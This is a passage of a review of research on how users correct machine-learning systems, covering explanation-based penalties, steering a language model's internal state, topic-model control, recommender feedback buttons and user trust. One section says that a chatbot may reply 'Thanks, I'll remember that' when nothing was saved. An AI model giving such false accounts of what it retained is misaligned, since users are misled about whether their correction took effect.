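In their main test, Ross and colleagues added grey patches to pictures of handwritten digits. The shade of each patch revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network's test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% on ordinary pictures. In one example, it read a 7 as a 3 because of the patch. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the level for ordinary pictures.

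A second test combined measurements of breast tumours with unrelated measurements of iris flowers that happened to predict the right answer. The network's accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data. After the researchers penalised the network's use of the flower measurements, removing them made almost no difference.

The method can work with few marked images. In the images with two rules, penalising the corners made the network switch to the other rule after the researchers had marked about 1,000 images, or 5% of the collection. Only 50 marked images were enough when every batch of training examples included some of them. But with few training examples, this correction lowered accuracy, apparently because the remaining rule was harder to learn. Penalising everything except the corners raised accuracy instead. The network reached 95%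 accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty.

The penalty is weakest for close decisions, which active learning tends to show users. With two classes, the gradient in the formula is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the network's underlying score (the logarithm of the odds), where p is the probability of one class. At p = 50% the penalty is zero, however much the network depends on the marked input. If a neural network gave the coach's email the same 53% for hockey and the assistant marked "goal", the penalty would be about 0.3% of that for an equally sensitive email with a nearly certain label. Ross and colleagues also tried using only the predicted class's probability, which avoids this problem, and found it about as good overall.

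*Right for Better Reasons* objects more generally that these gradients only approximate the boundary between the network's answers. Teso and colleagues describe several later methods that measure relevance in other ways, but report that no method was best on every test in a 2022 comparison. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that users will also find it hard to say which inputs are irrelevant when single inputs, such as pixels, mean nothing to them.

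#### When "ignore this" is the wrong correction

Both methods let the user say that something should not count. This suits a planted patch, but it would not fully correct many real errors. Ross and colleagues mention a model for pneumonia patients that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma are in fact at greater risk, but they had done better in the data because hospitals gave them better care. If a doctor marked asthma as irrelevant, the model would stop treating it as protective but would still not treat it as dangerous, as the doctor knows it to be. Ross and colleagues suggest letting users say which way a feature should count, but leave this to future work.

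Users may also see that a model's reason is poor without knowing a better one. For this case, Ross and colleagues train a series of models, penalising each for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert can then choose among models that are about equally accurate for different reasons. In the test with digits, the second model ignored the patches even though nobody had marked them, but some later models used them again.

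### Corrections that fit only the examples in view

A model can follow a correction exactly without improving. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with some training in machine learning to improve a program that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The program used about 6,460 words and phrases. Each participant went through 56 of the most informative ones and decided whether to keep or remove each. For each one, the screen showed the program's F1 score with and without it, measured on 100 reviews. The program retrained after every removal.

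| Average F1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 reviews behind the scores on the screen | .767 | .807 |
| 2,500 other reviews | .774 | .763 |

Participants spent about 17 minutes on changes that appeared to improve the program, but on average the improvement did not carry over to new reviews. The program did slightly worse on those reviews, but the drop could easily be due to chance (p = .230), so the study does not show that editing does harm.

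The displayed scores were probably mostly noise. Keeping or removing a single word changed them by more than four points on average, which is implausible for one feature out of thousands. The program was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that can vary from one training run to the next, and 100 reviews are too few to average out this variation. Participants did not follow the scores closely and relied much more on how emotional a word sounded. They removed about 28 words each, and removing the word improved the score for 14 of these, compared with 13 expected from random choices.

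Wu and colleagues simulated 97,200 editing sessions with different kinds of text, learning methods and editing habits to see whether the result was specific to one program. Overall, editing neither helped nor hurt. It helped slightly when the program had only 500 examples and hurt slightly when it had 5,000 (p < .001 for both). Fixing one misclassified document at a time was no worse than the other habits, though Wu and colleagues had expected it to do the most damage.

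The difference between small and large training sets fits the experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues, in which naming words helped the weak model much more than the strong one. A user's general knowledge helps a program most when it has seen few examples. However, the strong model still improved. The people who corrected it named words they believed were relevant and were not trying to raise a score. They could also say which sport a word indicated, whereas participants in the film-review study could only keep a word or drop it. Wu and colleagues warn against applying their result to other kinds of feedback.

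Showing users the training data can also lead them to confirm coincidences in it. If the email program shows that "Friday" is common in hockey emails and the user agrees that the word indicates hockey, the program counts the same coincidence twice, once from the data and once from the user. Designers can detect such errors only by testing the user's corrections on examples the user did not see while making them.

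### Correcting a language model through its prompt

Naive Bayes accepts few kinds of correction and follows them exactly. Users can give a large language model any correction they can put into words, but the model may not follow it. A correction in a prompt does not change the model's weights, so the model has to interpret it again each time, and the correction stops applying once it is no longer in the prompt.

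Some of the comment filters that Wang and colleagues tested kept making errors that their owners had tried to correct. The studies do not show how often this happened because the model did not follow a clear instruction, and how often because the instruction did not describe what the user wanted. This matters because rewriting the prompt can fix only the second problem.

### Steering a model from the inside

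If the model already contains the information it needs, a designer might correct it by changing its internal state, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 400 medical messages. Three physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous, for example because of a drug interaction or an emergency in pregnancy. The task was to identify which messages needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, caught 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Steerling-8B, a model built to route its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, caught 51.

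The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the physicians' judgment from Qwen's internal state. It separated hazardous from benign cases with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 98.2%. This means that a randomly chosen hazardous case would get a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one 98.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Basu and colleagues infer that Qwen has nearly all the information it needs but often fails to use it.

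#### What the steering achieved

They tried to close this gap in several ways. In Steerling, they set the concepts most associated with each type of hazard to chosen values. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the internal state into thousands of features, ideally with only a few active at a time, and turned up the 20 features most associated with hazards. They also calculated the average difference in Qwen's internal state between hazards it had caught and hazards it had missed, and added a multiple of it to the internal state as the model wrote its answer. They did this at two neighbouring layers, with slightly different versions of the method.

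| Intervention | Misses fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features turned up | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random shift, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

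In Steerling, changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones, and both broke more correct answers than they fixed. The strong shift at layer 23 gave the best result, raising the number of hazards Qwen caught from 65 to 80. At a strength of 1, the same shift fixed five misses and broke five correct detections, much like a random shift. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random shift at strength 10, but the comparison at strength 5 suggests the direction mattered.

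Basu and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot reliably correct errors, and suggest that steering a model while it runs may have fundamental limits. The table shows that these particular interventions gave poor control, but the claim that they failed despite near-perfect knowledge inside the model is less well supported.

#### How much the model knew

The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its behavior. It gets this by subtracting the share of hazards Qwen caught (45%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%), but the two aren't directly comparable because AUROC measures how well scores rank hazardous cases above benign ones. On accuracy, which the paper also reports or allows one to calculate, the probe was right in 96% of cases and Qwen in 70%. This gap is still large, but about half the size of the reported one.

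It is also unclear whether the probe measured medical knowledge. One physician wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real messages from patients. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in the physician's half, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would be right in 80% of cases, with an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe did better, but its AUROC was already 96% at the first layer of the network, before the model had done much with the text. Differences in vocabulary and style may explain much of its success, in which case the probe would be right for the wrong reasons, like the network that used the grey patches.

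The number of misses is uncertain too, because a program counted a miss whenever it found no phrase such as "call your doctor" in Qwen's answer. Qwen often gave the same advice in other words, such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. A better list of phrases raised the number of hazards caught from 65 to 105, a gain of 40, compared with 15 from the best steering. Basu and colleagues argue that the fault affects steered and unsteered answers equally. But steering may have changed how Qwen phrased its advice, and the program would have counted a switch to a listed phrase as a fixed error.

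#### How fair the test of steering was

The sparse autoencoder had little chance of succeeding. The researchers trained it on only the 400 cases, about 63,000 tokens, and it was not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features active at once. Changing the features produced no corrections and no disruptions in any condition, including doubled strength and random features. The researchers attribute this to later layers compensating for the change, but a software fault that kept the change from reaching the model would produce the same result.

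Other choices may have made the steering look more effective than it is. The researchers tested the shift on the same hazards they had used to calculate it. Their comparison of methods also counts only hazardous cases. A shift that made Qwen recommend urgent care to everyone would fix every miss and lose no correct detections, but it would also raise a false alarm in all 256 benign cases.

The study covers two small models and one task, so it cannot establish a general limit. Basu and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Li and others made a model's answers more truthful by shifting its internal state. But making a model more truthful in general is a different aim from correcting it in particular cases. A clinic needs the model to react to a dangerous message but not to a harmless one that looks similar, and applying the same shift to every message is poorly suited to making that distinction.

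Teso and colleagues describe FIND (2020), a method that gives users firmer control of the internals of smaller text classifiers. It shows a word cloud for each feature the network has learned, and the user can switch off features that should not affect its predictions. If a spam filter has learned to react to words like "love", for example, the user can disable that feature. FIND enforces this for every prediction, so the network cannot keep using the feature. As with the other methods for removing wrong reasons, the user cannot add anything the network has not learned.

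Basu and colleagues also suggest running the probe alongside the model, without steering, and sending suspicious cases to a person. If the probe worked as well on new messages as on these 400, the clinic could correct many of the model's errors without any control over the model.

### Whether explanations specify anything to control

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue in *Position*, a July 2026 conference paper, that most methods for explaining models have no "well-defined object of control". The methods reveal something about the model but do not specify what can be changed, who may change it or within what limits, so someone who acts on an explanation may break something elsewhere. The paper cites studies in which steering with sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods.

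It supports its broader criticism of the field with two surveys. The first used a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers on explanation from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a study with users. In a check of 25 answers, the language model's answers matched the researchers' 88% of the time. The second survey asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Thirteen had trouble fitting explanations into their work, but 26 found them moderately or very helpful.

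None of these figures measures how many methods specify something to control. A paper without a user study can still state exactly what a user can change, as Ross and colleagues do in their formula. The claim therefore rests mainly on the researchers' knowledge of the field. One could test it by checking what each method lets the user change and within what limits.

| Method | What the user can change | Main limit |
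|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words without feedback | Nothing | The user can only watch |
| EluciDebug | How much each word counts for each class | One setting per word, whatever the sentence |
| CAIPI | The training examples | Uses the explanation only if the label is right |
| Right for the right reasons | The penalty on each input | Can only say "ignore this" |
| FIND | Which learned features the network uses | Can only switch features off |
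| Rule overlay | The output in cases that a rule covers | The model itself stays the same |
| Turning up hazard features in Qwen | The strength of 20 features | Had no effect on the answers |

Teso and colleagues describe the rule overlay, a 2021 method by Daly and others. It explains a model's decisions as rules, such as approving a loan if the applicant is over 26. The user can edit a rule, for instance by changing 26 to 30, and the system then corrects the model's output wherever the edited rule applies, without retraining the model.

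Most of the methods in the table specify what the user can change. So do the others in the overview by Teso and colleagues, which states how feedback enters the system for each of its 22 entries. Ten add a term to the loss, as Ross and colleagues do, and six change the training data, as CAIPI does. But Teso and colleagues chose these methods because they accept feedback. If 77% of the 617 conference papers proposed a new method, there were about 475 new methods in two years, and 22 counterexamples do not refute the claim that most of them fail to specify what the user can change. That claim is plausible for research on explanation as a whole, but wrong for the part that deals with interactive learning.

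The last row of the table shows that specifying an object of control is not enough. Basu and colleagues stated exactly which features they changed, in which layer and by how much, but the answers stayed the same. A designer also has to show that the change affects the output and fixes the error the user had in mind.

The papers cover who may make a change in much less detail. Those on CAIPI and the penalty method refer only to a user or an expert, and in the main experiments the researchers supplied the corrections themselves. In a bank, a developer might be able to retrain the loan model, while a loan officer who spots an error has no authority to do so. Moshkovitz and colleagues give a similar example of an expert who needs to enforce a safety rule but is not allowed to retrain the model. A rule overlay would suit such a person, provided the bank has decided which rules a loan officer may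 edit.

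## Showing users what their feedback changed

A loan officer who edits a rule needs to know whether the edit changed the decisions she had in mind. It may have left them as they were, which is a problem of adherence, or changed decisions about other applicants as well, which is a problem of stability. Update speed also matters, because if the system is slow she may have moved on to another file before the results appear.

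In an opaque system, users often can't tell these problems apart. Suppose the coach's assistant names "pitch" as a baseball word, and a program that shows only labels still files the email under hockey. The program may not have used the correction, may have used it without the label changing, or may not have updated yet. If the program also shows how much weight it gives each word, the assistant can see whether "pitch" has gained weight. The assistant might also notice a failure that the labels don't reveal, such as a change in the weight of "team" for no apparent reason.

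### Topic models as a test case

Renner studied these failures with topic models, which sort documents into themes, or topics, without any labelled examples. They treat each topic as a list of words with a probability for each, and each document as a mixture of topics. Renner used 9,178 complaints tweeted at US airlines. One of the ten topics in an early version began with "united, bag, bags, luggage, lost", which is easy to interpret. Another began with "jetblue, http, time, united, email", and eight of the 12 people who tried that version named it as one of the worst.

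Users can edit the topics in a topic model, for example by adding "suitcase" to the luggage topic or merging two topics that mean the same thing. After the program recalculates the model, users can check whether "suitcase" is now in the luggage topic's word list and whether other topics have changed. Other topics often change because all the topics draw on the same words and documents, so moving a word into one topic can take it out of another.

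### Measuring control

Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2019), in *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?*, proposed a measure of adherence that they call control. For edits to a single word, it compares how far the word moved in the topic's list with how far the user wanted it to move:

control = (rank before − rank after) / (rank before − rank the user asked for)

If a user drags "suitcase" from tenth place in the list to second and the program puts it sixth, control is (10 − 6) / (10 − 2), or .5. A score of 1 means the word went exactly where the user wanted, and a negative score means it moved the wrong way. When a user creates a topic from a few chosen words, control is the share of those words that appear in the new topic.

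Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of building an edit into the model. One changes the prior, which is the model's assumptions before it counts any words. When the user adds a word to a topic, the program adds imagined occurrences of that word, as EluciDebug does, until it matches the topic's most common word. The other uses a constraint, which pushes the word's real occurrences into the topic but can't create new ones.

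The difference matters most for rare words. In one test, Kumar and colleagues added "injustice" to a topic about law, where it ranked 1,035th. The prior method moved it to first place. The constraint method moved it only to 631st, because the word did not occur often enough in the documents to rank higher. If the user wanted it in first place, control was (1,035 − 631) / (1,035 − 1), or .39. But a user who can see only the top 20 words would think the feedback had changed nothing.

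For a broader comparison, the researchers simulated users who edited topics from 7,000 news articles. They tested two versions of the prior method, one fitted by repeated random sampling and the other by a mathematical approximation. The table shows average control for a simulated user who tries to make each topic more focused.

| Edit | Priors, sampling | Priors, approximation | Constraints, sampling |
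|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Remove a document | 1.00 | .85 | 1.00 |
| Merge two topics | 1.00 | .99 | 1.00 |
| Add a word | .98 | .98 | .86 |
| Create a topic | .98 | 1.00 | .81 |
| Split a topic | .87 | .93 | .79 |
| Move a word within the list | .56 | .44 | .19 |

All the methods removed words well, but priors gave more control over edits that promote words. Constraints produced topics with higher coherence after most types of edit. Coherence is scored from −1 to 1 and is higher when a topic's main words often occur together in Wikipedia. However, the average changes in coherence were about a thousandth of a point or less, which few users would notice, though they could easily notice a missing word.

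When a simulated user tried to create topics from random words, the methods based on priors included nearly all of the words, while the constraint method included only 8%. Giving users less control may be better when the documents don't support the topic they request. Kumar and colleagues leave open how a system should tell users that their request conflicts with the data.

### What users noticed

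*Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* used only simulated users. The researchers tested the same three methods with real people in *Digging into user control* (2020), which Renner's dissertation describes in more detail. They recruited 100 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and analysed the results of 95. Each participant spent 20 to 45 minutes improving ten topics of airline complaints, as if preparing to write a travel blog post.

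| Average | Priors, sampling | Priors, approximation | Constraints, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured adherence | .84 | .82 | .70 |
| Top words replaced in topics the user had not edited | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| Seconds per update | 15.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |
| Agreed that the tool made the changes they asked for (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Agreed that the tool made other, unexpected changes (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

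The systems differed in measured adherence, stability and speed, but of the three, only participants' ratings of adherence differed reliably (p = .042). When asked what they disliked, 42 of the 95 participants mentioned slow updates and 21 mentioned lack of control.

This order probably depends on how slow the system is. In an earlier study by Renner, 12 people used a version that updated in less than a second, and none named speed as the most frustrating problem. Four named keeping track of what had changed, three named instability and one named lack of control.

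Few people had strong views on instability, although *Digging into user control* describes it as polarizing. Twelve participants mentioned it as unexpected, two said they liked it and two said they disliked it. In the earlier study, eight of the 12 people noticed it, of whom two were pleased, three didn't mind and three were unhappy. One of the pleased participants had removed some words and found that their replacements improved the topic. Instability may bother people mainly when it undoes their work, since they objected when an update brought back a word they had removed or when it spoiled a topic they were satisfied with.

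Participants noticed poor adherence for some edits but not others. Those who used the constraint method gave low ratings for adding a word (4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.1 and 6.5 for the prior methods) and for moving one (2.9, compared with 4.9 and 5.2). But they rated creating a topic 6.1, even though the new topics contained on average only 53% of the words they had chosen. With the prior methods, new topics contained all the chosen words and the ratings were about the same. Participants could have found the missing words by comparing the new list with their own, but apparently few did. This supports Storms and colleagues' suspicion that people overestimate their ability to notice when a system ignores their settings.

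Trust and frustration did not differ reliably between the three systems, and nearly everyone thought their topics had improved. Users' general opinion of a system is therefore a poor measure of whether it follows their feedback.

### Previews and highlighted changes

A system can show users what a correction changes, or preview what it would change, so that they don't have to compare the results themselves. Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues (2020) tested both ideas with a news site in *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation*. Participants had five minutes to choose articles to read on a flight. They could "like" articles, and a panel showed four recommendations based on their likes.

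The researchers varied when the panel changed. In the preview version, it showed the new recommendations as soon as the user hovered over the "like" button, and changed back if the user did not click. In the other versions, it changed after every like, after every third like or never. For some participants, the panel also marked the differences, showing new articles in yellow and removed ones greyed out and crossed out.

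In a laboratory study with 11 employees of a technology company, eight preferred the preview. They liked seeing the effect of a click without committing to it, and some worried that a careless like would spoil their recommendations. Nine liked the delayed version least. Nine also preferred having the changes marked, because otherwise they were unsure whether anything had happened.

In an online study with 567 people, participants clicked "like" more often when the panel changed after a delay. They averaged 7.5 likes with one display and 8.5 with the other, compared with about 4.8 when the panel changed immediately or never. The laboratory interviews suggest that they did this out of frustration. One participant said, "I was trying to get my recommendations to change." A company would be wrong to count these likes as approval, and a model trained on them would learn preferences that people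 did not have.

Schnabel and colleagues also conclude that the preview made people more selective, because they were less likely to click after hovering over the button. But hovering was how people looked at the preview, so many would have done it without intending to click. The number of likes did not differ reliably between the preview version and the versions that changed immediately or never. People who did click in the preview version were more likely to use the resulting recommendations, which is better evidence that the preview helped.

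Previews are only practical if the system can calculate them quickly. The news site calculated them instantly in the user's browser, but the topic models in *Digging into user control* took 15 to 20 seconds per update. A preview that covers too little can also hide instability. If the coach's assistant is about to name "goal" as a baseball word, a preview of the coach's email will show only that its label becomes correct. A list of all the emails that would change folders could show that some hockey messages would move too.

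Some participants disliked seeing the crossed-out articles, which distracted them and made one person "panic a bit". Schnabel and colleagues suggest highlighting only additions. This suits a reading list, where a lost recommendation matters little, but it would be a poor choice for an email program or a loan model, where users need to know when a message disappears from a folder or an applicant no longer qualifies. Such systems could show removals in a separate list.

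### Undo and honest notices

Users who cannot reverse a correction may be afraid to make one. In Renner's earlier study, people could undo edits only until they saved them. One participant never saved because she "didn't want to start from scratch" if something went wrong. Others wanted a history of their changes or a way to freeze a topic they were happy with. Renner recommends undo and a way to lock parts of the model.

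The system in *Digging into user control* let people undo edits after the model had updated. Thirty-six of the 95 participants did so, 58 times in total. They most often undid topic deletions, although the program had carried out every deletion exactly as requested. Renner suggests that they were experimenting, perhaps to see how a deletion would affect the other topics.

Undo is harder to provide for a learning system than for a word processor. If the assistant adds "suitcase" to a topic and then removes it, the program recalculates the model twice, and the model may not return to its original state. The designer therefore has to store earlier versions of the model. If many people share the model, restoring an old version would also discard everyone else's later corrections.

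When feedback has no immediate effect that a system could preview or undo, users need a notice of what happened to it.

| What happened to the feedback | What the notice should contain |
|---|---|
| The model followed it | The outputs that changed, with an undo button |
| The model followed it partly | How far it got, such as "injustice" rising from 1,035th to 631st place |
| The system stored it for the next update | The date of that update, and the fact that nothing has changed yet |
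| The operator collects it only for statistics | The fact that it will not change the user's results |
| The model could not follow it | The reason, such as too few documents containing the word |

When the model cannot follow a correction, Renner suggests that the system either explain why or change what is on the screen without changing the model. Changing only the screen is harmless if the user just wants to name a topic. But if the screen lists "injustice" first when the model ranks it 631st, the explanation is unsound and gives the user a false impression of control.

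### Whether feedback buttons on platforms work

Recommendation services rarely show users what a "dislike" changed. For *Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems*, Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler (2020) interviewed ten regular Netflix users. Many felt they had little or no control over their recommendations, even though they knew about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. One assumed her ratings had a large effect because she seldom gave any. Another believed Netflix used what her friends on Facebook had watched. Users who can't see what their feedback changed have to experiment to find out whether a button works.

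The best-known experiment is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study of YouTube by the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each person to one of four groups in which pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, or to a control group in which it did nothing. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. Research assistants judged the similarity of about 44,000 of the 163 million pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgments assessed the rest.

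| Signal sent to YouTube | Reduction in unwanted recommendations, compared with the inactive button |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Mozilla concluded that the controls don't really work. The figures show that they had some effect, but even the most effective one left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. According to the trade news site Tubefilter, the rate of bad recommendations was 39% with the inactive button and 35% after users clicked "dislike" or "not interested".

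Mozilla's standard was strict because it counted every later recommendation of a similar video as a failure. Someone who rejects one football video may still want to see others, and Mozilla acknowledges that a single click perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole subject. The 6,147 people who used the button rejected about five videos each, which gave YouTube little information about their preferences.

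*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of TikTok, tested what happens when a user is much more persistent. The researchers had automated accounts watch videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting until TikTok recommended many more videos on that topic. They then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts. Because the copies started with the same history, any large difference between their later feeds would come from how they behaved next.

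In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 recommendations for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped every one, and 4.75% for copies that marked each one as "Not Interested". This last share was not reliably different from the share for a new account. In ten of 15 further runs across the three subjects, "Not Interested" reduced unwanted videos more than skipping did. The other five showed no reliable difference.

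TikTok's button worked much better in this test than YouTube's did in Mozilla's. The tests differed in platform, year and how the accounts were used. The automated accounts marked every relevant video and had no other interests, whereas Mozilla observed people using YouTube normally. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) notes that automated accounts cannot match the realism of a field experiment like Mozilla's. Few people would be as persistent as the automated accounts, and some may never find TikTok's button, which appears in the "Share" menu or when the user presses and holds a video.

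Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the effect lasted. They had some accounts start watching the unwanted subject again and compared them with accounts that kept rejecting it. The subject came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping, but in only five of 15 after "Not Interested". They call this return a relapse and see it as a limit on users' control. TikTok could equally have been following a new preference, since the accounts had watched the videos in full. But a person who is trying to stop gambling may want an earlier "Not Interested" to outweigh a moment of weakness, and TikTok cannot tell from viewing alone which preference to follow.

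Kaplan and colleagues did not test controls that show people the interests a platform has inferred about them and let them edit the list. Users could see their edits in the list, but deleting "sports betting" might not remove betting videos from their feed. Researchers could test this with the copying method by deleting the interest from one copy of an account, leaving it in another and comparing the next few hundred recommendations.

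Official audits in the European Union have not provided this kind of evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain how their recommendation systems work, and outside firms audit their compliance. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), the auditors of Facebook and Instagram confirmed that users could select and change their preferred recommendation option. A control that has no effect could also pass that check. TikTok's auditors said they could not get enough evidence about changes to the system to determine whether changing the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the audit period.

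### What a chatbot retains from a correction

A chatbot's replies can also mislead users about what their feedback changed. If a user corrects a wrong date, the chatbot may reply, "Thanks, I'll remember that." The model generates this sentence in the same way as any other, so it is not evidence that the product has stored the correction.

A correction in a prompt applies only within the current conversation, unless the product has a memory feature that saves it and supplies it to the model in later ones. The company that develops the model may also use conversations or ratings to train a new version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the new version may not learn one user's correction.

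An accurate reply would state how long the correction will last, for example "I'll use this date for the rest of our conversation." If the product has saved a note, the interface should show the note itself and let the user edit or delete it. The software that saves the note should produce this confirmation, since the model might generate one even when the save failed.

Users can test whether a chatbot has kept a correction by opening a new conversation and asking the same question several times, first with the memory feature on and then with it off. If the chatbot usually answers correctly only when memory is on, it has probably kept the correction. Users can find out only from the company whether it has also stored the conversation for training.

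## Keeping users' trust in line with the system's accuracy

Few users will open a new conversation just to test whether a chatbot has kept a correction. Most go by a general impression of how often a system is right, which also affects how closely they check its outputs. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on fact-checking with AI, defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct output.

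| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts its output | Correct decision | Over-reliance |
| The user rejects its output | Under-reliance | Error caught |

Trusting a system too much or too little weakens accountability. Suppose a bank's loan model gets one file in five wrong. A clerk who thinks it gets one in a hundred wrong has little reason to check its decisions, so most of the errors will go unreported, and the people responsible for holding the bank to account will not hear of them. A clerk who thinks the model gets half the files wrong will override many correct decisions, and the developers who read her error reports will have to separate real faults from false alarms.

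Users need a realistic estimate of the model's accuracy, but to catch its errors they also need some way of recognising them in individual cases. A clerk may know that the model is right in 80% of files without knowing which ones it gets wrong. If she can't tell, and her own judgment is right less than 80% of the time, she will do best by accepting all of the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

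### How correcting errors affects trust

Giving feedback can change how accurate a system seems. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people review 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. The researchers prepared boxes marking the human faces in the photographs and presented them as the work of an AI system. They included mistakes in 18 of the pictures, such as a box around something other than a face or a face without a box.

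All participants judged whether the system had marked each picture correctly. About half also corrected its mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. They told the others only that the researchers would receive their answers at the end. Regardless of any corrections, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some people in each group, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

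People who corrected boxes trusted the system less (F = 7.61, p < .01) and thought it less accurate (F = 6.99, p < .01). The researchers had expected corrections to increase trust when the system improved and reduce it when the system did not. But people who made corrections trusted the system less whichever way its accuracy changed. Participants rated the improving system as having changed for the better, so they had not simply overlooked the change. Correcting boxes accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust, a fairly small effect.

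Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that corrections make errors more memorable. People who disagree with the system have to stop and redraw a box instead of moving on to the next picture. The extra work may also have annoyed them. Another possible explanation is that only the people who corrected boxes expected the system to learn and had to wait for it. Some of them may have trusted it less because it did not seem to improve as promised, although this would not explain the lower trust among those who saw it improve.

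The researchers treat the lower ratings as a bias, but their tests compared the two groups' ratings with each other, not with the system's true accuracy. If people who made no corrections overrated the system, making corrections could have made the others more realistic. Excessive distrust is still a reasonable worry. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators switched off automatic alarms they did not trust, and accidents increased.

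### Perceived accuracy when nothing changes

In July 2026, the same researchers published three further experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. The system was right 80% of the time in every round of each experiment.

The first used the face pictures again, to separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of believing that the system was learning. Some people only marked each picture as right or wrong, and others also corrected the boxes. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the system would update between rounds and others that their answers were for quality control. Two of the four resulting groups consisted of people from the 2020 experiment.

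The other two experiments used a naive Bayes classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It highlighted the five words in each passage that had most affected its decision. The researchers had made it treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as history words so that it would have flaws to correct. One group could give no feedback, another corrected the labels, and a third also replaced the highlighted words with their own choices. The researchers told the people who gave feedback that the classifier would learn from it, but it never did. The participants were online workers in one experiment and computing students in the other.

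| | Faces | Passages, online workers | Passages, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Explanation | None | Five words | Five words |
| Perceived accuracy over the three rounds | Fell (F = 11.88) | Rose (F = 99.33) | Rose (F = 14.19) |
| Effect of the kind of feedback on perceived accuracy | Not significant (F = 3.71) | Not significant (F = .95) | Not significant (F = .87) |
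| Effect of the kind of feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant (F = .85) | Not significant (F = 1.51) |

The clearest result is how perceived accuracy changed over time. People who looked at faces thought the system was getting worse, while people who read passages thought it was getting better. Perceived accuracy of the text classifier rose in every group, including the one that gave no feedback and had no reason to expect improvement.

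The online workers all read the passages in the same order, so the later passages may by chance have made the classifier look better. The researchers varied the order for the students, and the rise in estimates remained but was smaller, accounting for about 5% of the variation compared with 17% for the online workers. The order may therefore explain part of the first result, although the two groups themselves also differed.

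A designer could counter this drift by displaying a running count of how often the system was right. The participants were already judging every picture, so the interface could have shown them that the system was right on 24 of the last 30. This only works where users can recognise errors, because a count from users who miss half the errors would make the system look more accurate than it is.

### A summary that goes beyond the results

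The researchers write in the paper's summary that giving feedback in the face task lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. They found this in 2020, but not in the new experiment, where they report no significant effect on trust. They also treat the effect on perceived accuracy as not significant, reporting p = .050. The correct p is about .057, given an F of 3.71 and the size of the experiment.

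The kinds of feedback differed significantly only in how people thought the system had changed. Those who corrected boxes perceived more of a change for the worse than those who only marked pictures as right or wrong. Even this difference barely reaches the usual threshold of p = .05 (F = 3.95).

The new experiment does not refute the 2020 finding either. It had 107 participants instead of 153, so it was more likely to miss a small effect, and it is not an independent test because it reuses some of the earlier data. It also gives only weak evidence that believing in the updates makes no difference, because people who had been promised updates agreed only mildly that the system used their feedback correctly (4.71 out of 7).

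### Whether subjective feedback removes the distrust

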